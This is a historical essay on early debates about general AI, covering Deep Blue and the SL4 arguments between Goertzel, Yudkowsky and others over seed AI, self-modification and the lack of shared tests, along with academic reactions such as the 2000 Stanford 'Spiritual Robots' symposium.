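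Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, also thought Deep Blue was too narrow to deserve much credit for intelligence. He wrote that it could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up. But in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) rejected the popular argument that the machine showed no intelligence at all because its search was "blind". He argued that any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not intelligent, and that the operations of a single neuron look just as blind. He called the machine a "little bit" intelligent. He attributed its progress, like EQP's proof, to many small improvements, and saw no big breakthroughs coming. That agrees with Hanson's view of how AI advances, and gives little support to the expectation of general AI within a few years.

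Searle objected, more radically, that Deep Blue did not understand chess. He compared it to a man who knows nothing of chess but wins games by following a rule book for exchanging symbols, which are meaningless to him but stand for positions and moves. This objection has no bearing on how soon machines would match human abilities, because Searle assumed, for the sake of argument, that computers would do everything Kurzweil said they would. Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books that he had used Deep Blue to contrast human and machine approaches to chess, not as evidence of superior intelligence.

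### What machines could never do

Deep Blue gave the optimists a good reply to sceptics who had set limits on what machines could do. According to Kurzweil, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted that machines would never match human skill in areas ranging from chess to writing books about computers. Kasparov had said much the same in 1989. Deep Blue proved them wrong about chess by beating the world's best player in public, under tournament conditions. Specialists had underestimated it too. A year before the rematch, McDermott had told his students that computers were many years from challenging the best humans, and he later admitted he was wrong.

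Kurzweil also accused sceptics of changing what counts as intelligence. He quoted a prominent professor who said after the match that all we had learned was that championship chess does not require intelligence. Kurzweil argued that if people stop calling a skill intelligent once a machine acquires it, they will eventually conclude that no human activity requires intelligence. He cited Alan Turing's 1947 remark that we are little tempted to see intelligence in behaviour we can explain and predict.

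The charge was fair against people who had called chess a test of intelligence until a computer passed it, but not against McCarthy, who had stated his objection eight years earlier. In any case, proving that a machine could do something once thought impossible did not show that general AI was near. Anyone who had thought a computer could never become chess champion had to reconsider in 1997, but someone who expected general AI in 2100 had no need to change that date.

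Moravec tried to fill this gap by comparing the growth of computing power to a flood. He imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction among the peaks. The rising water would cover each in turn. On this view, it did not matter that Deep Blue could only play chess, because more computing power would bring machines the other skills too. But this assumes that computing power is what machines lack for each remaining skill, which Hanson had already questioned in his exchange with Moravec. Even on Moravec's account, the flood would take decades to reach the peaks.

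### Did the programs carry over to other tasks?

A success is better evidence about general intelligence when it carries over more fully to tasks its builders did not have in mind. If a program can handle a new task unchanged, the generality is in the program. If people first have to describe the task to it, they have done part of the thinking. If they have to write a new program using the same method, most of the generality may be theirs.

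| Success | What it could do unchanged | What people had to supply for a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Play chess | New rules and scoring for checkers; for Go, methods that nobody yet had |
| EQP | Attempt other proofs in its formal language | A translation of the problem into that language |
| Dictation software | Transcribe speakers it had not heard before | New recordings and training for another language |
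| Road-following programs | Follow similar roads | A different vision program |
| Remote Agent | Run Deep Space 1 | A model of the new equipment |

Kurzweil asked what else the search method behind Deep Blue could do, and answered that a programmer could replace the module that generates chess moves with one for another game. Given the rules of checkers, he said, it would beat almost anyone, and given axioms in place of moves, it would prove theorems. He also cited a backgammon program that had beaten the human champion in 1980. Backgammon is a less convincing example. The dice can fall in 21 different ways at each turn, so a program cannot look nearly as far ahead as in chess and depends more on how well people have taught it to judge a position.

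Remote Agent came closer to passing, since its designers had intended it for more than one machine. NASA Tech Briefs (2002) described it as reusable software for spacecraft, life-support systems and chemical plants. But these are all sets of valves, switches and sensors that engineers understand well enough to model, and nobody could write a comparable model of a conversation or a kitchen.

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people through conversation. One judge recalled in American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* that he could always tell after a couple of questions, even though each terminal kept to a single topic. When he asked one program for its views on declawing cats, it replied by asking what pets he had as a child.

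Methods that learned or evolved their own solutions carried over to the widest range of tasks. Kurzweil described neural networks that recognised faces at cheque-cashing machines, classified cancer cells and predicted share prices. Evolutionary programs had designed jet engines for General Electric and halved the number of expensive colour changes in General Motors' paint shops. These tasks have almost nothing in common, so the methods were more general than Deep Blue's chips. But each application still started from scratch, with people choosing the examples and deciding what counted as success. Kurzweil included a warning about this from John Koza, who evolved computer programs. One program evolved to stack blocks met every requirement but took 2,319 moves, because the designers had forgotten to ask for a short solution.

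## What did the builders say of one another's designs?

The builders of Deep Blue and Remote Agent were not trying to build a general mind, so the success of those systems was little help in judging a design for one. Other people trying to build one were best placed to judge it. Four designs came up repeatedly between 1998 and 2002.

Goertzel's Webmind was a network of nodes and links in which many small programs recognised patterns in one another and created new ones. After the company collapsed, he began a successor called Novamente. Yudkowsky's *General Intelligence and Seed AI* was a design on paper. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) described a mind as five successive levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Voss's *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002) proposed a program with only the skills it needed to learn anything else.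 Pei Wang, Webmind's director of research and first paid employee, had spent about ten years on the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a program that reasons from incomplete knowledge.

### Does a mind emerge, or must someone design each part?

Goertzel began with a theory he called the psynet model, in which a mind is a self-organising network of "actors" that find patterns in each other. In 1994 he wrote a small version, which could support few actors and did nothing interesting. Goertzel explained in *Digital Intuition*, a 2001 book about Webmind, that by late summer 1998 the team had concluded that a few kinds of node and agent would not be enough on the machines they had. They added separate modules for reasoning, language, categorisation, evolutionary learning, numerical data, and feelings and motivation. Goertzel said the change augmented his theory and did not refute it, but it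 brought Webmind much closer to Yudkowsky's view that a mind needed many specialised parts.

They still disagreed about how much a designer had to know in advance about what the parts would do together. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to plan a program's first thought, an early milestone, completely, with nothing emergent about it. Freer thoughts would come later. Goertzel expected the modules to produce useful behaviour that nobody had planned.

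The disagreement became specific in June 2002, over Goertzel's suggestion that people would pass on their ways of thinking to an AI by solving problems with it, without spelling them out. In an exchange preserved in Goertzel's reply of 23 June, Yudkowsky asked what kind of algorithm would extract a way of thinking from a record of what people had said. He predicted that nothing would happen if Goertzel did not know in advance how this would work. Goertzel answered that he had a fairly detailed idea of how it would. Novamente would use *schema learning*, its general method for learning procedures. He compared this to how mathematics students learn which strategies suit which problems, mostly by reading proofs, because textbooks rarely state the strategies.

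The comparison shows that people can learn this way, but not how a program would. Yudkowsky's demand was reasonable, and Webmind had already had one expensive disappointment of the kind he predicted, when its program failed to learn language unaided. But the demand also counted against his own plan, because he had admitted in April 2001 that no designer could be sure of having every part a mind needs.

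Goertzel judged most other projects by whether they had a theory of the whole mind. In his survey of April 2001, he wrote that de Garis had impressive hardware but no clear account of how to get intelligence out of it, and that Japan's fifth-generation project had failed for lack of a theory. He thought the Cog robot project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology might succeed, but only after decades, because it started with animal-like perception and movement. A small Israeli company, Artificial Intelligence Enterprises, was also building a conversational program, but he thought it relied on the statistics of language and neglected deeper thought. However, he described his own psynet model as a conceptual framework "compatible with a vast number of possible AI systems", so it gave builders few reasons to prefer one design to another.

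The argument about emergence was still going on in September 2005, when Goertzel defined an unpredictable emergent behaviour as one that could in principle be predicted from a system's parts, but only with an extreme amount of computation. Michael Wilson, who spoke partly for the Singularity Institute, wanted a certain amount of strong predictability and thought further debate would achieve little. If a design depends on behaviour that is unpredictable in Goertzel's sense, its builders have to finish it and run it to find out whether it works, so any completion date is very uncertain.

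### How much should the program know at the start?

Webmind's team first hoped that the program would learn language without supervision. When this failed, they gave it linguistic rules learned from collections of sentences that people had analysed. Goertzel considered this only a partial solution, because a program must be able to adapt what it is given. The team therefore built a simple simulated world of files, directories and financial data, where "Baby Webmind" could connect words with things it did alongside its teachers.

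Voss wanted to build in much less. His program would have a general ability to learn and acquire specific knowledge by itself. On 10 December 2001 he told the SL4 list that he had started a company, provisionally called Adaptive Intelligence, to develop an effective general intelligence engine, "probably also the first". In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, he wrote that his programmers did not need AI experience because the project covered "totally new territory". He therefore had a low opinion of existing work, but no direct criticism by him of Webmind or of Yudkowsky's design has come to light. He had earlier said that 80% of the people working on general intelligence started from wrong premises, but he did not name any of them.

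Webmind's trouble with language was the only practical evidence in this dispute, and it counted against relying on learning alone. But the evidence was limited to one team's methods on late-1990s computers. The chatbots that later overtook Cyc learned language from text on a far larger scale.

Wang's case for NARS started from what a mind lacks. He defined intelligence roughly as the ability to work and adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. As Goertzel summarised it, such a system has to meet five conditions at once:

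- It has limited computing power and storage.
- New tasks can arrive at any moment, and all of them have deadlines.
- It can form guesses that go beyond its evidence and that later evidence may refute.
- It accepts any new knowledge it can represent, even if this conflicts with what it already believes.
- It reorganises its own memory to save time and space, on the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

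For example, a program that has met ten friendly dogs may guess that dogs are friendly, act on the guess because it has no time to investigate, and revise it after meeting the eleventh. A system that accepts only what it can prove from its axioms could not make the guess.

Goertzel preferred his own definition, which concerned only behaviour, because how a system achieves its goals "under the hood is another story". But he thought any real system that achieved complex goals would have to meet most of Wang's conditions. He used a similar argument against other approaches. In December 2000 a list member who built prediction software proposed information theory as a foundation for AI. Goertzel replied that the theory's methods were optimal only under assumptions that no real mind satisfies. He thought the interesting features of minds, such as the division between short-term and long-term memory,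 were ways of coping with limited memory and speed.

Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, made the point with an imaginary machine that has almost unlimited resources. The machine records everything it has perceived and done. It then searches all programs up to some very large size for a simple one that would probably have achieved its goals in the past. It runs the best candidate until it finds a better one. Goertzel thought the machine would need only a few hundred lines of code. But there are about 2 × 10^90 possible programs of just 300 bits, or fewer than 40 characters of text, so no computer could carry out the search. He thought evolving the program instead would be faster, but that "millennia might be an optimistic estimate" for complex goals.

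This supports Wang's claim that limited resources are central to the problem of intelligence, but it is not evidence that the rules in NARS were the right way to cope with them. Goertzel's team had their own doubts, and wrote a second version of Webmind's reasoning module using what they called Probabilistic Term Logic, which resembled NARS but took its formulas from probability theory.

### The "Seed AI milestones" thread

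In February 2002 several SL4 members discussed how a program might modify itself, in a thread called "Seed AI milestones". Goertzel distinguished three levels, which he described by analogy with a brain:

- The basic learning mechanisms and the way the brain represents knowledge stay fixed, as in humans, but it can learn and change its higher-level methods of learning.
- The brain can also alter its components, for example by adding new neurotransmitters or changing how its neurons conduct signals.
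- The brain can rebuild itself at the molecular level and replace its neurons with entirely different structures.

He admitted that these categories were crude. He said he could give them a mathematical form, but not that day: "Maybe next month!"

On 27 February Yudkowsky replied with his own distinction. In *weak* self-improvement, an outside process adds to a store of content but does not become more powerful. Human culture is an example, since people have accumulated knowledge without changing their brains' hardware. In *strong* self-improvement, the process that makes the improvements also improves. He counted learning as weak if its basic mechanisms stayed fixed, and any change to the components as strong. He added that it was unsafe to infer from culture or evolution that a strongly self-improving mind would grow at least exponentially in its early stages, or at most exponentially later.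 This was more cautious than his claim to Hanson in 1998 that growth would be either flat or sharp.

Yudkowsky classed the case that mattered most to Goertzel as weak self-improvement. In this case, a program with fixed source code learns better ways of learning, then uses them to learn more. This is strong self-improvement by Yudkowsky's own definition, because the improving process has become more powerful.

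In Goertzel's first planned experiments, Novamente would rewrite its "schema", the small programs that controlled its thinking, rather than its own C++ source code. The schema were in a simpler language called Sasha. Yudkowsky similarly said in KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) that Flare would let an AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code". Both men had thus concluded that ordinary programming languages were poorly suited to programs that rewrite themselves.

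### Szegedy's objection

Christian Szegedy, writing from an address at the University of Bonn, objected within half an hour of Yudkowsky's message that Goertzel had confused the material of a mind with its abstract structure. He argued that computing systems can differ in what they can do or in how efficiently they do it. Almost any reasonably complex system can carry out every computation that another can, given enough time and memory, so Goertzel's levels could differ only in efficiency.

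To show that they did, Goertzel would have to specify relevant tasks, define a measure of efficiency, and prove that the levels differed on it. The proof would need a lower bound, which shows that no program of a given kind can finish the task in less than a certain time. Szegedy said such bounds were almost impossible to establish for most systems and tasks. He was not an expert in the theory, but he thought a real result of this kind would have excited specialists so much that he would have heard of it.

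Szegedy was right about the mathematics, but the choice of level still mattered because efficiency could decide whether a project succeeded. Goertzel had written in the same thread that a schema would at first run about a hundred times slower than an equivalent C++ program, and that he hoped to reduce this to ten times. The slowdown affected only the schema, not the whole system. But if computers double in speed every 18 months, a hundredfold slowdown would take ten years of hardware progress to offset, and a tenfold one would take five.

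The following month Goertzel published definitions in which he largely conceded the question of principle. He now used *noetic* self-modification to mean a change in a system's state that makes it more intelligent, and *dynamical* self-modification to mean a change in its ways of thinking that does the same. He had tried to define a third kind, *substructural*, for changes to the basic components, such as giving a person a brain implant that does arithmetic at high speed. But he couldn't see how getting the implant differed qualitatively from learning a new mental skill, and thought the two differed mainly in extent.

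He suggested treating a program as a stack of layers instead: hardware, operating system, programming language, AI program, and the parts of the AI program that are easy to change. Intelligent changes to the lower layers would generally have larger effects. He also argued that a finite system that never changes its components must eventually reach a ceiling. Szegedy's argument does not rule out such a ceiling, because it assumes enough time and memory. But Goertzel acknowledged that nobody had calculated or proved anything with the formal definitions.

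### Who predicted that explicit coding would fall short?

The thread's most general criticism came from Eugene Leitl, who preferred to evolve minds, in a message that Samantha Atkins quoted in her reply. Leitl argued that each person can build systems only up to a certain complexity, and that a team's limit is not dramatically higher and may even be lower if the team is large. He believed that general intelligence is not a property of a simple system, so he predicted that engineers "coding an AI explicitly" would fall short. He also asked whether there was any reason to expect more success than Lenat had with Cyc.

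Atkins answered, "So we do a seed." She also pointed out that a good architect can divide a complex system into simpler ones, as long as each subsystem and the interactions between them stay below the limit. This is how engineers build most large software. But Webmind did not meet her condition. Goertzel had written in 2001 that such a system is hard to program and debug because each part gets its meaning largely from its interaction with the others. The version his team completed that January had hundreds of interacting parameters.

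Leitl objected to Novamente's slow schema language too, arguing that a program bootstrapping itself to intelligence needs more resources, not fewer. Goertzel accepted the slowdown because it kept the system simple enough to manage. Atkins agreed and thought an automated process could recover some of the lost speed later. She was less sure about self-modification, since even human experts had few reliable methods for improving software towards a goal. Yet she believed that most software could become ten times better without much specialised knowledge, and that people usually left it alone for fear of breaking it.

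### Would the program learn code or language first?

By June the argument had moved to which skills an AI would acquire first. Goertzel thought it would understand human knowledge well before it could make drastic changes to its own source code. Yudkowsky found this "extremely odd". He expected the AI's understanding of code to stay well ahead of its understanding of language. He argued that an AI can experiment with code quickly, and that code does not refer to an outside world the AI has never seen. In his view, an AI working with code can also find its own solutions and use its own concepts, whereas human language depends on human senses.

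Goertzel replied that code needs much more complex reasoning than everyday language, which is why most people can't program. Everyday language, he said, draws on wide experience but mostly simple thinking. Sentences in which one "every" depends on another are rare in English, while similar structures are common in programs. He added that people learn to program largely by reading other people's code and working with experienced programmers, and would learn far more slowly without this help.

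Both men had a point, since code is easy to practise on and good programming is hard to reason about. But practice helps only if the AI can tell which of its attempts are better, a question Gingell had raised in 2000. Yudkowsky had the stronger case for tasks with a clear test, such as whether a routine sorts a list, but rewriting a mind is not such a task. Goertzel concluded that Yudkowsky's approach was very unlikely to lead to a seed AI in the foreseeable future, though he said he would be happy to be wrong.

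| Critic | Target | Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, June 2002 | Goertzel | Had not said how an AI would absorb ways of thinking from people | Schema learning would do it, as students learn from proofs |
| Goertzel, June 2002 | Yudkowsky | Expected self-modification too early | Code is closer to an AI's own world than language |
| Szegedy, February 2002 | Goertzel | Levels of self-modification differ only in efficiency | A month later, Goertzel called the difference mainly one of extent |
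| Leitl, February 2002 | Anyone coding a mind by hand | The system would be too complex for any team | Atkins: divide it into subsystems, and build only a seed |
| Leitl, February 2002 | Goertzel | A slow internal language wastes scarce resources | It keeps the system manageable |
| Voss, as Goertzel reported in 2001 | Most researchers on general intelligence | Wrong premises | Goertzel agreed |

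### Milestones and the missing common test

Goertzel judged progress by what a user would see. The first full version of Webmind was supposed to converse in simple English, learn people's preferences, report on its own state and predict economic data. Yudkowsky's milestones mostly concerned the program's internal workings. In one, programmers write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, check that it works, and delete it. They then put the AI in a simulated world where the symbol would be useful and see whether the AI forms the symbol again without help. This is a precise test of concept formation, but it applies only to a program with the kind of symbols Yudkowsky had in mind.

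In January 2002 a list member asked what would come between useful tools and a working general intelligence. Yudkowsky said one intermediate step would be a system whose modules communicate but which does nothing interesting as a whole. Goertzel's team had reported something similar a year earlier, when all of Webmind's modules first ran together, though too slowly for most products. By Yudkowsky's standard this may have been progress, but an outsider could not have distinguished it from a system that would never do anything interesting.

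Nobody seems to have tested any two of the builders' systems on the same task. Yudkowsky had no AI program to test, and Voss was still hiring at the end of 2001. Goertzel wrote that Webmind's most systematic testing had been in financial analysis, which would have been an odd test for the others. He also argued that an IQ test for AI would have to wait until there were many intelligent programs of the same type, since human IQ tests already work poorly across cultures. Even within Webmind, which had two sets of reasoning formulas for the same job, no experiment had settled when each set was better.

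The builders could have used a modest common test without an IQ scale. Yudkowsky had guessed that an AI could learn tic-tac-toe partway through his milestones, so each builder could have tried to teach the game to a program with no built-in knowledge of board games. Failure would have been informative, although passing would not have proved general intelligence. In a later roadmap for general AI, Adams, Arel and colleagues, including Goertzel, still described choosing suitable tasks as a challenge, and they proposed seven scenarios as milestones.

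The builders could not examine one another's designs closely either. Goertzel published the opening chapters of *Digital Intuition* but showed the rest only to selected people who signed a non-disclosure agreement. *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel 2002) says that the mathematical design of Novamente filled a 300-page manuscript, which was also unpublished. That same month, Yudkowsky said the Institute was prioritizing internal design documents over more publications. Harvey Newstrom, a list member, offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and said he would probably pay to see the documents.

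### What they all took for granted

Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Voss all assumed that a small group could write the essential architecture of a mind. They blamed earlier failures on wrong theories, narrow aims or lack of money, not on the size of the task. Leitl questioned this, but he was not building a mind by hand. Goertzel called the hardware of 2001 "barely adequate", and Yudkowsky thought software was the main constraint, so neither expected to wait long for faster machines.

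They also assumed that self-improvement would continue once it began. Goertzel wrote on SL4 in February 2002 that he believed Novamente, when complete, could start a hard takeoff. When he presented his own ideas about an AI's values alongside Yudkowsky's theory of Friendly AI, he asked which values were likely to survive repeated self-modification. Nobody in these exchanges pressed Hanson's question of whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

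These rivals were also not fully independent of one another. Goertzel and Pennachin were editing *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book for which Yudkowsky and Voss wrote their 2002 papers. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* quotes Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. A year after giving that praise, Goertzel told Yudkowsky that his approach was very unlikely to produce a seed AI.

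## How did academic AI researchers respond?

The rival builders knew one another and shared many assumptions, so university researchers could have given a more independent opinion. They would most likely have published it in *AI Magazine*, the journals *Artificial Intelligence* and *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, or the proceedings of AAAI and IJCAI, the field's main general conferences. The volumes for 1998 to 2002 still need checking for reviews, citations or rebuttals of Yudkowsky's documents and of Webmind. It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky, Goertzel or Voss ever submitted work to any of these venues.

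A search of the full texts and reference lists for the names of the builders and their systems would find most direct mentions. It would miss rejected papers, private letters, talks that nobody wrote up, and articles that argued against self-improving programs without naming anybody.

A few academics commented elsewhere, such as Moravec and Duch on hardware and Szegedy on Goertzel's levels of self-modification, but none of these comments amounts to an academic review of a design.

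The builders made little effort to get a response from academic AI researchers. Yudkowsky doubted that telling them about his plans was worth the controversy. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), which takes the builders' side, several researchers had independently concluded by 2001 that it was time to return to AI's original aim, and they wrote a book together, *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel was one of its editors, so contributors did not have to convince an editor who doubted the whole project.

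### Had the field given up on general intelligence?

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* also gives the builders' explanation for the lack of interest. John McCarthy and the other founders of AI wanted machines that think, learn and reason as people do. When this proved much harder than they expected, researchers began working on one kind of problem at a time. Programmers then supplied most of the intelligence that solved each problem, and few people still asked how to build a system with general intelligence of its own.

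*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historical column in *Communications of the ACM*, traces this change through textbooks. A 1963 anthology used in early courses opened with Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook had the more practical goals of making computers more useful and understanding the principles that make intelligence possible. In 1983, Elaine Rich chose a definition of AI that let her avoid defining either "artificial" or "intelligence".

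By 1996 Doyle and other researchers were dividing the field into ten areas. The ninth, cognitive modelling, included building integrated systems that reproduce features of human thought, so work on whole minds had a place only as one speciality. A report by AAAI, the field's American professional society, described its aims as products. One was an "intelligent project coach" that would help engineers design an aeroplane by recording their decisions and reasons, without needing to be an expert itself.

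Not everyone welcomed the change. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher and one of the field's early leaders, described the same move from general problem-solvers to specialised "performance programs". In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he argued that AI was entering another transition, which would revive efforts to build programs with general, humanlike competence. These would use the specialised programs as tools, much as people do. On this view, the narrow work would contribute to the general goal. A general program could send a chess position to Deep Blue and a conjecture to a theorem prover, and would itself only need to determine when to use each.

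Nilsson's article shows that general intelligence was a respectable subject. It opened the summer 1995 issue of AI Magazine, ahead of articles about mobile robots, including a team that collected rubbish (contents page, *Vol. 16 No. 2*). But Nilsson was predicting a change of direction, a much weaker claim than predicting a finished mind. Ten years later he was still urging the field to take human-level AI seriously, in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!"

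McCarthy also thought the original aim still stood. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers that cites a book from 1998, he answered "Yes" when asked whether AI aims at human-level intelligence. He wrote that most AI researchers believed this would take new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would happen. This contradicts anyone who offered a schedule, although McCarthy did not address the builders. They could have replied that they had found the missing ideas, but only a working program could have shown whether they were right, and they did not have one in 2001.

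Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, had changed his mind about how hard it would be to create AI. American Heritage quotes his 1967 prediction that the problem would be substantially solved "within a generation", and his 1982 admission that it was one of the hardest science had ever undertaken. By 2003 he was complaining in public that the field had made little progress on common sense since the 1970s, and that graduate students were wasting years building simple robots. His complaint is consistent with Voss's view that most of the field was not working on general intelligence, but it does not support a short schedule, because a neglected problem can also be very hard.

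Researchers still disagree about what AI research should aim for. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus and makes it harder to choose good goals. They want researchers to pursue several goals that are more specific.

### Failed promises and a Renaissance flying prize

Like Minsky, Herbert Simon had made an embarrassing forecast. In the 1960s he predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A second round of disappointment followed in the 1980s, when a boom in AI start-ups collapsed. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, recalled that early successes with expert systems had set off the boom and sent conference attendance soaring, and compared the unrealistic expectations to those of the dot-com years.

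Sue Curry Jansen, who studied how AI researchers described their work to the public, returned to the subject in 2000. In *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), she recalled that the first generation's grand vision seemed to be deflating so badly that the field might prudently retire it. In such periods money was scarce, and researchers tended to replace the label "AI" with terms such as "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". Researchers who avoided the label had little to gain from a public debate about superhuman minds.

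Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, came closest to publishing a verdict on projects of this kind. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), he explained why AI researchers had mostly stayed out of the Loebner Prize for conversational programs. He imagined a yearly Renaissance prize for human-powered flight that had led to little progress after 25 years because everyone was still making springs. Shieber thought AI was in a similar state. He believed that only people who underestimated the problem attacked it directly or expected it to be solved soon, and that the useful work was basic research.

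Shieber wrote four years before Yudkowsky's first draft, so he was not replying to it. His comparison also depends on the disputed claim that AI researchers in the 1990s were as far from their goal as Renaissance inventors were from theirs. But the comparison does explain why a specialist might dismiss a direct attempt without reading the details.

James Allen was less sure that specialists could judge how far away general AI was. In *AI growing up* (1998), he warned that the public wrongly treats a chess program as superintelligent but may find a program that understands language unremarkable, and that researchers could be just as wrong about which problems are hard. His warning applies equally to sceptics who are certain that general AI is a century away and builders who expect it in two years.

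Researchers could at least ask to see some progress. Hayes-Roth (1997) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that a field should be able to demonstrate incremental progress, though not necessarily every day or week. Webmind might have met this standard with its separate modules, but Yudkowsky's documents could not, because there was no earlier version of the program for a new one to improve on.

### The symposium at Stanford

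Academics did discuss machines beyond human level in public on 1 April 2000, at a Stanford symposium titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Its organiser was Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University whose program Copycat was one of Yudkowsky's five breakthroughs. The sponsors included Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy. Admission was free, and an audience member's account in Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) put the attendance at 700 to 800.

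The positions below come mainly from Craig Kaplan's notes, excerpted in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), and from a report Mike Linksvayer (2000) sent to the Extropians list.

| Speaker | Background | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and author | By 2050, $1,000 would buy at least as much computing power as all human brains combined |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics, Carnegie Mellon | Robots would improve over several decades until they could reason |
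| Bill Joy | Chief scientist, Sun Microsystems | People should stop developing the most dangerous technologies |
| John Holland | Inventor of genetic algorithms, University of Michigan | There was too little theory of intelligence, and software was improving far more slowly than hardware |
| John Koza | Inventor of genetic programming | Machines could match people at some tasks, but a whole mind needed much more computing power |
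| Ralph Merkle | Nanotechnology researcher | Stopping research would leave the technology to "bad guys" |
| Kevin Kelly | Editor at *Wired* | Machines would fill many niches without replacing people |
| Frank Drake | Astronomer, SETI Institute | Spoke mostly about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence |

Holland's objection, the most important one for the builders, was that people had only a very slight understanding of intelligence and would not get far without much better theory. He compared the problem to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades with little success because, he believed, the theory was not good enough. When Kurzweil claimed that something like Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power) also applied to software, Holland asked for his reasons. Linksvayer reported that Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. When Holland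 asked Joy how much operating systems had progressed in thirty years, Joy replied that their function is fixed, according to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*.

The lack of a theory was a bigger problem for a small team that meant to finish by 2010 than for Kurzweil, who had allowed decades for other people to find one. The team needed the theory almost at once. Seven weeks after the symposium, Yudkowsky announced that the theory of general intelligence had arrived.

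Koza tried to measure the difficulty in computing power. He estimated that the brain has about 10^12 connections and that each handles a signal in about a thousandth of a second, so it performs

10^12 × 1,000 = 10^15 operations per second.

Koza measured computing in "brain-seconds", each the amount he estimated a human brain does in one second. A 500-MIPS computer, typical of AI work in 1998, needs about 23 days to do one brain-second of computing. His own programs evolved designs, such as electronic circuits that people had already patented, and had begun to match human results when they used between one and three brain-seconds. He concluded that evolving a whole mind would take vastly more computing power.

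His figures also allow a more hopeful reading. An engineer takes much longer than three seconds to invent a circuit worth patenting, so by Koza's measure, evolution had used less computation than a person. Linksvayer also pointed out that once a program has evolved a skill, people can copy the result as often as they like, so the search has to be run only once. Neither point shows that evolution could produce a mind, but both weaken the claim that a mind is out of reach because even these small experiments took so much computation.

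Moravec was the most optimistic academic roboticist on the panel, but his schedule was still three or four times as long as Yudkowsky's. In a transcript of his talk, *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, he recalled that in 1979 a robot at Stanford took five hours to cross a thirty-metre room. He thought 1,000 MIPS now gave a robot roughly the brain of a guppy. He expected a self-guided vacuum cleaner before 2010, and general household robots with the abilities of a lizard perhaps as early as 2010. The next generation, about ten years later, would learn from experience as a mouse does. A third would rehearse its actions in an internal simulation of the world, and a fourth would add abstract reasoning. He expected the whole development to take thirty or forty years.

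In Moravec's account, sales from each step would fund the next, and an industry would do the work through trial and error. This is closer to Yudkowsky's original plan for an industry than to his later plan for a private team, but Moravec's scheme did not depend on a program taking over its own development.

Kelly answered the symposium's question "NO WAY". He later explained his reasoning in *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, published on The Technium, where he went through the title word by word, starting at the end. He counted a generation as 25 years, which puts 2100 only four generations away.

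The panel was not a fair sample of academic opinion. Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked it, and Linksvayer noted that Hofstadter had invited nobody who believed intelligence requires a biological brain. Slashdot reported that none of the speakers seemed to expect Moore's law to stop holding. They disagreed about when intelligent machines would arrive and how dangerous self-replicating machinery would be. Holland and Koza were therefore not rejecting artificial minds on principle when they doubted the pace.

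Hofstadter said afterwards that he had heard nothing really new. He later described Kurzweil's and Moravec's books as mixing good ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that it was hard to separate them. Much later he was far more alarmed. In an interview quoted in *douglas hoftstadter concerned about ai xrisk*, he said that AI's accelerating progress had caught him and many other people off guard.

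### Why answer Kurzweil and not the builders?

Hofstadter held the symposium because of the two books that Kurzweil and Moravec had published in 1999. Accounts of it do not mention Yudkowsky, Goertzel or any other small team with a design. The announcement, which Engelbart (2000) forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, said the books were "not the works of crackpots" because leading national newspapers had reviewed them, often very favourably. Joy had just published a long warning in *Wired*. Searle had also written against Kurzweil, as did the sceptical essay in *American Heritage*, which called it dubious to assume, as Kurzweil did, that computing power would keep growing exponentially.

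The critics responded to Kurzweil and Moravec, although Goertzel's claim was easier to test. Kurzweil and Moravec were forecasting the course of a century, while Goertzel had promised a first version of his system within 18 to 24 months of getting funding. But Kurzweil and Moravec had a large readership. A professor who thought their forecasts misleading therefore had a reason to correct them, whereas very few students or journalists were likely to ask about *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

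These public replies left most of the builders' case unanswered. Critics told Kurzweil that faster computers alone would not produce the right software. Yudkowsky agreed that software was the main constraint, but he and Goertzel said they knew what to write. Answering them required reading their designs and identifying what was missing, as Finney, Gingell and Fehlinger did on the Extropians list. Foresight Institute's *controversial spiritual robots debate now online* praised the symposium as the best debate on machine intelligence in academia in years. The Institute was not neutral, since Merkle was one of its people, but the remark suggests that such debates were rare.

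### What would silence mean?

If the journals and conference proceedings contain nothing about the seed AI documents or Webmind, academics may not have heard of them. This explanation is weaker for Webmind, a sizeable company whose founder had written academic books. It also cannot explain silence from Moravec, who had published in the same small journal as the transhumanists. Letters, subscriber lists and records of visits to the websites would show who had seen the documents.

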